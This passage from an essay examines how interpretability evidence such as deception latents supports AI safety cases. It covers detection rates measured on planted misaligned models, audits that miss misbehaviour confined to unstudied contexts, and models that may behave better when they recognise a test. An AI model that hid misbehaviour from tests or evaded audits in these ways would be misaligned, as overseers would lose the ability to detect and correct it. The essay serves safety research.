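A faulty latent does little harm when researchers are only exploring data, but errors matter more when a company is deciding whether to release a model. If the company cites an inactive deception latent as a reason to release it, whoever approves the release needs to know what that latent could miss.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Companies in dangerous industries often write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted them, and interest in safety cases for advanced AI has grown since 2024.

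Suppose a company wants to use a model to process invoices and claims that the model will not knowingly approve forgeries. Its evidence is that a deception latent stayed inactive in 10,000 tests. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the latent is active whenever the model deceives and that the tests resemble the real work. Most of the assumptions discussed so far belong in this argument, so a safety case that omits it leaves them unstated. Feakins and colleagues found this fault in a published example of an AI safety case, which attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

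A defeater is a reason why part of a safety case may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which would defeat the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. In the invoice case, one defeater is that a more specific latent may have absorbed the deception direction, which would undermine the inference from an inactive latent to an honest model. Another is that the test invoices may be mislabelled, which would undermine the evidence itself.

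Feakins and colleagues also object that many AI safety cases rely on developers finding no problems shortly before release. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one step in showing that they are safe. An inactive latent, like a successful test flight, can support a safety case, but it provides little evidence about whether training was likely to produce a deceptive model.

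### Finding a representation and ruling one out

Researchers may use the same SAE to claim that they found a representation and that no dangerous representation is present, but the second claim needs much more support. For the first, they have to show that a latent is valid, meaning that it responds to the stated concept and not to something that merely accompanies it. Comparisons with null models help, and a claim about behaviour also needs interventions. The first claim doesn't depend on how many other features the dictionary lacks.

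Missing features matter a great deal for the second claim, because any of them could be the dangerous one. Researchers also need to know how often their search succeeds when there is something to find. They can estimate this from planted cases, which are models deliberately trained to have the property they are searching for.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a dangerous representation is present, and let d be the detection rate. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing

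probability that one is present = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

With p at 10 percent, the result depends heavily on d:

| Detection rate | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An incomplete dictionary limits the detection rate, d. If the dictionary has a 50 percent chance of including the dangerous feature, and researchers recognize the feature 90 percent of the time when it is included, d is 45 percent. Olah roughly guessed that missing features outnumber those found by 100 to 1. For a feature picked at random, that would make d about 1 percent, and finding nothing would lower the probability from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

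Estimating the detection rate d takes many planted cases. A search that finds three out of three planted cases could still have a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is at least 95 percent, at the same confidence level, would take 59 successes in a row. The estimate applies to real cases only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

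### From the 2024 sketch to the 2026 risk reports

In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three sketches of how a company might argue that a model with sophisticated strategic abilities did not pose a sabotage risk. One relied on interpretability, but the forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* quotes Grosse acknowledging that none of them fully succeeds.

In the interpretability sketch, researchers would use the method to support a claim that certain features were absent. They would first identify "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these were active more than a handful of times while the model was in use, the company would discontinue it and return to a weaker one.

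Goldowsky-Dill points out a difficulty with this plan in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*. A feature of high concern must almost never be active in ordinary use, or the company would have to withdraw the model. But dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur in its training data. Researchers would have to find the feature elsewhere, for example in the model before its safety training, or in activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. They would then have to assume that the same feature would be active if the model really misbehaved. Goldowsky-Dill thinks evidence could show that this is likely, but could hardly justify high confidence.

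Features that are harmful only in some contexts are easier to learn. For example, a model may lie harmlessly in a party game, which gives researchers examples for learning a deception latent. They would still need to test the latent on serious cases.

A reply defending the sketch agreed that finding such features was an open problem. It suggested that a combination of features might work better than a single one. For example, an alarm could require a feature for harmful intent to be active and features for a fictional character to be inactive. This would avoid some false alarms, but a fictional-character feature that activates by mistake would suppress a real alarm.

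UK AISI, the British government's AI safety body, was also cautious about what safety cases could achieve in 2024. It suggested using interpretability to detect misalignment, with support for the method's accuracy from a red team (people who try to make the method fail) or other evidence, in effect asking for a detection rate.

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a full assessment of a deployed model, Claude Opus 4. They called it a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply they had reached a predetermined level of safety, whereas they were describing the level of risk as they saw it. They judged the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report. Both agreed with the assessed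 level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

Anthropic's 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful goals across a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in a narrow set of them. Interpretability helps support the company's claims that it found no dangerous coherent goals and would have found any that existed. Researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic considers it likely, but not certain, that this work would have caught a coherent misaligned goal active in many contexts. It does not consider it likely that the work would have caught misalignment confined to contexts nobody studied.

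A calculation shows why the two judgements differ. Suppose investigators study 50 unrelated contexts and always recognize a harmful goal when it is active. They have a 99.5 percent chance of seeing the goal at least once if it is active in a tenth of all contexts, but only a 4.9 percent chance if it is active in one in a thousand.

The report gives interpretability limited weight. Anthropic writes that it does not yet understand its models' internal states well enough to assess the models definitively from those states alone. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't rule out deception in humans either. The conclusion therefore also depends on the model's training, its measured abilities and experience with earlier models.

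"Likely" is a verbal estimate of a detection rate, and the planted cases in the report support it only indirectly. In one exercise, people using some of the company's methods identified concerning behaviour in a model trained to be subtly misaligned. In others, an automated audit of behaviour found 7 of 10 planted quirks and judged all four subtly misaligned models to be worse aligned than their baselines. A person working with an automated agent found all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. These exercises tested the wider audit on weaker models, and none measured a separate detection rate for interpretability.

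A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that researchers therefore suppressed internal directions related to recognizing tests and ran behavioural evaluations again. Some forms of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

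Anthropic treats this as some evidence that the model was not hiding worse behaviour in the more extreme tests, but relies mainly on observations of real use inside the company, where recognizing a test is not an issue. The update also states two important limits: there was no direct evidence that suppressing these directions would reliably reveal such misbehaviour, and the researchers did not use the technique in their most realistic tests.

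If suppression left most of the model's recognition of tests intact, it would barely change the test results, whether or not the model was hiding anything. To add the missing check for this, researchers could train a model to misbehave only when it thinks a situation is real, then count how often suppression exposes the misbehavior.

The same update reports that the audit missed a planted model. That model misbehaved only under conditions the audit did not cover, although the company's monitoring of model use detected the harmful behaviour. Anthropic regards the miss as consistent with its general view that audits may fail to find rare behaviours. That is fair, but it means the company has no measured detection rate to cite for such behaviours. The update also states that audits detected misaligned models in all earlier exercises, although a footnote records the three quirks out of ten that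 the automated audit missed.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low, in February, to low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this threat as one of three in the report and the one that Anthropic treats most formally. A single rating for a whole threat doesn't show how much the interpretability evidence contributed. The person who approves a release also needs to know this, because if the rating would be the same without that evidence, it doesn't depend on the method's assumptions.

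### How often researchers disclose their assumptions

A company that cites interpretability research relies on its assumptions, which many papers leave unstated. Lin and Liu audited papers that use causal language, such as "circuit" or "mediator", for identification assumptions. These are the conditions under which the evidence singles out the proposed cause over other possible causes.

In Lin and Liu's study, one coder first examined ten papers, including a search of their main text. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of the assumptions, and four stated none. Two coders then classified 30 papers and again found no such section. Depending on how strictly Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 used a validation metric in place of an argument for the causal claim. For example, a paper might report that steering with a latent changes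 the output and treat this as support for its whole account of the mechanism, although the result doesn't show that the latent is atomic.

The result for the 30 papers is weaker than it sounds because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a particular section. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, although it covers only ten deliberately chosen papers and only one person coded them.

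The coders also disagreed often. On disclosure of assumptions they gave the same code to 57 percent of papers, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42 percent. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0.26 here. It was between 0.43 and 0.56 for the other three questions. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. An unclear coding rule would have the same effect, so the audit shows a common problem without measuring its frequency precisely.

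They propose that a paper making a causal claim should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or state what finding would count against it.
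5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

For the GPT-2 circuit that chooses between names such as Mary and John, the list of assumptions would include the usual ones for activation patching, such as that patching does not activate dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues later showed that patching a subspace can change the model's output by activating such a pathway.

### What to write down

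Lin and Liu's norm applies to causal claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar report for any interpretability finding that is meant to be more than exploratory. The table applies that paper's steps to a latent that supposedly recognizes forged invoices.

| What to report | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Target | The kinds of invoice, the question about the network, the explanations allowed (single latents, say) and the measure of error |
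| Residual risk | How many forgeries even the best single latent misses |
| Identifiability | Every latent or set of latents that does equally well |
| Uncertainty | How much the result varies with the seed, the data and the settings |
| Null models | What the same search finds in a random network or with shuffled labels |
| Scope | Whether the latent describes, predicts or causes the behaviour, and which rival explanations remain |

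Researchers could still choose a target that makes their preferred explanation come out best. The paper accepts this but recommends that they report the choice, so that readers can recognize it as an assumption. If several explanations fit perfectly, asking fewer questions about the network cannot reduce the number that do.

Besides listing the assumptions that could fail, someone has to keep track of whether they have. Gohar and colleagues designed Defeater Cards for this purpose after reviewing 46 papers and identifying 16 things that records of defeaters should contain. Each card has answers to six questions and a header with an identifier, type, version, date and status. The next table shows an example card for the claim that interpretability would have caught a dangerous goal in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic itself acknowledged the defeater, but the rest of the entry is invented.

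| Question | Fields | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Affected claim or evidence; description; source | The investigation would miss a goal that is active only in contexts nobody studied. Source: the company's stated limits |
| Why? | Rationale; underlying assumptions; severity | A claim of absence needs broad coverage. The argument assumes that the studied contexts represent real use. Severe for narrow misbehaviour, minor for goals active almost everywhere |
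| Who? | Tools and expertise involved | Interpretability researchers, and people who know how customers use the model |
| When? | Trigger; frequency; stage of the system's life | The model meets an unfamiliar task or gets a new tool after release. Frequency unknown |
| Where? | Component; operating conditions | The interpretability part of the alignment assessment, for all deployments |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation; reliability; limitations; remaining risk | Plant narrow misbehaviours and count how many investigators find. Triggers that nobody thought to plant remain a risk |

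Gohar and colleagues noticed that some published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work". "SAEs are imperfect" is the equivalent in interpretability. To answer the format's questions about when and where a failure occurs, the writer has to describe a particular failure, which someone can then test. Gohar and colleagues tried the format on a drone and a molecular device, but have not yet studied how other people use it.

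A complete record is of little use if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) worry that hurried schedules and AI-written documents make this lack of understanding more likely. Their proposal has two parts.

The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It connects the argument to evidence, checks that the argument's parts fit together, compares it with outside knowledge, and identifies "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but accurate enough to be useful. "Each feature is a single direction" could be one, depending on what the decision requires. It is accurate enough for estimating the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not for following how the model determines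 where to break a line.

The second part is a Personal Understanding Statement by the decision-maker. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. They may rely on specialists for some parts if they explain why that trust is justified.

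The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand, and records how well they grasp each item and whether their decision depends on it. A manager may not know how an SAE's encoder works, and this might not matter if specialists have tested its output. But if the manager approves a release because a latent was inactive, without knowing whether the dictionary is likely to include rare features, the decision depends on something they don't understand. The manager must then find out, give a good reason for trusting someone else's judgement, or not decide.

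Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The exercise led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. But they had developed the method themselves, and they didn't carry out the tests they had devised for decision-makers. There is no evidence yet that the method leads to better decisions.

### A worked entry for Claude Fable 5

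In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic states that internal analysis shows the model is aware that some actions are transgressive. This claim requires evidence that the internal signal represents such awareness, but it doesn't require a complete dictionary, because it is a claim to have found something.

The entry below covers only that statement. "Unstated" means the statement omits the detail, so a reader would have to look for it in the rest of the card.

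| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim type | A representation exists. "Aware" may also suggest that it influences the model's choices, which would be a causal claim |
| Method, layer and model version | Unstated |
| Actions studied, and permitted actions for comparison | Unstated |
| Diagnostics run | Unstated |
| How often the signal appears, with and without a transgression | Unstated |
| Diagnostics a reader needs | The checks in the next table |
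| What the statement can't support | That the model is unaware whenever the signal is absent, or that it has no other dangerous representation |

The assumptions depend on the method. Suppose the evidence is an SAE latent or a linear probe that is active when the model takes such an action. Each row of the next table gives an assumption, a way to test it, and the conclusion that would still hold if only that assumption failed.

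| Assumption | Diagnostic | Conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The signal stands for transgression | Compare the same action with and without permission, and try texts that only mention rules | The model represents something that often accompanies transgression, such as talk of permissions |
| The signal reflects what the model learned | Run the same analysis on a network with random weights and with shuffled labels | The transcripts contain clues that the method can read without any recognition by the model |
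| The signal concerns the model's own action | Compare it with cases in which the model reads about someone else's misconduct | The model recognizes transgressions in text, but perhaps not in its own conduct |
| The signal comes before the action | Measure it token by token | The model may have recognized the transgression only afterwards |
| One direction captures the concept | Look for other latents, planes or curves that carry the same information | The model may still be aware, but the signal's strength is a poor measure of how aware it is |
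| The model uses the signal | Ablate, patch and steer, keeping the reconstruction error and adding matched controls | The information is present, but nobody has shown that it affects the action |
| The examples are representative | Count every case, including those in which the signal was absent | It happened in the selected cases, and its frequency is unknown |

Most of these failures would weaken the finding but leave it useful. The second would do the most damage. If the model had already written that it was not allowed to do something, a probe might only detect those words, which anyone could find by reading the transcript. The analysis would be more informative on transcripts without such a statement.

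None of the failures in the table would show that the model was unaware, because the network may recognize the transgression in a way the signal doesn't capture. Evidence from activations also can't settle whether a model has conscious experience, so "aware" is best read here as "has the information available".

With the missing details, Anthropic could replace the statement with a more exact one:

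*In N of M actions that reviewers judged to exceed the model's instructions, a latent that distinguishes forbidden from permitted versions of the same action was active before the model acted. It was also active in K of L permitted actions. Switching it off changed the model's choice in J of the N cases.*

The causal result matters to the safety case because better instructions might fix a model that transgresses by mistake, but wouldn't necessarily stop one that recognizes the transgression and goes ahead. An action without the signal isn't necessarily a mistake, though. To claim that the model didn't recognize a transgression, the company would need to know how often the latent misses transgressions that the model does recognize.

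### Cost, box-ticking and false precision

Preparing a safety case takes time. The 2025 pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people to produce a 60-page report, according to the summary of Bowman's 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many checks take little compute, because researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty and several null models need at most one run of the network.

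That answer works well for probes, but an SAE for a random network has to be trained from scratch, and a planted case may require a new version of the model. It makes sense to do this extra work only for evidence on which a decision depends, using the second question in Barrett and colleagues' register to identify it. If removing the interpretability evidence wouldn't change the decision, a short note on its limits is enough.

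Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely approve what a company has already decided. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt thinks AI safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Lin and Liu concede that a required section could fill up with stock phrases. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records many minor defeaters and leaves out the serious ones.

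A company can fill in any form badly, so a better safeguard than more forms is for each entry to name a result that would change the conclusion, and for someone outside the team to choose some of the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a case fits together only because its authors narrowed the system's boundary or left out awkward facts. They also suggest giving decision-makers a plausible but flawed AI-written argument to see whether they notice the flaw.

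Published reports can still be worthwhile. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of regular risk reports, but changed position because Anthropic disclosed a good deal of new and sometimes alarming information it did not have to release.

Numbers can also make a report look more exact than it is. A detection rate of 70 percent, based on 7 successes in 10 tries, is compatible with any true rate from about 35 to 93 percent, even if the planted quirks were a fair sample of real ones. The drone example from Gohar and colleagues has a similar problem. According to its filled-in card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds violated a 2-second limit, which doesn't follow without more information about the rest of the response.

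Describing a method's detection rate in words instead of numbers does not reduce the uncertainty. One reader might take "likely" to mean 60 percent and another 95 percent. If both start from a 10 percent chance that a dangerous goal exists, a search that finds nothing would leave the first at 4.3 percent and the second at 0.6 percent. A company can avoid this ambiguity by giving the raw count, such as 7 detections in 10 tests, and explaining how it chose the tests.
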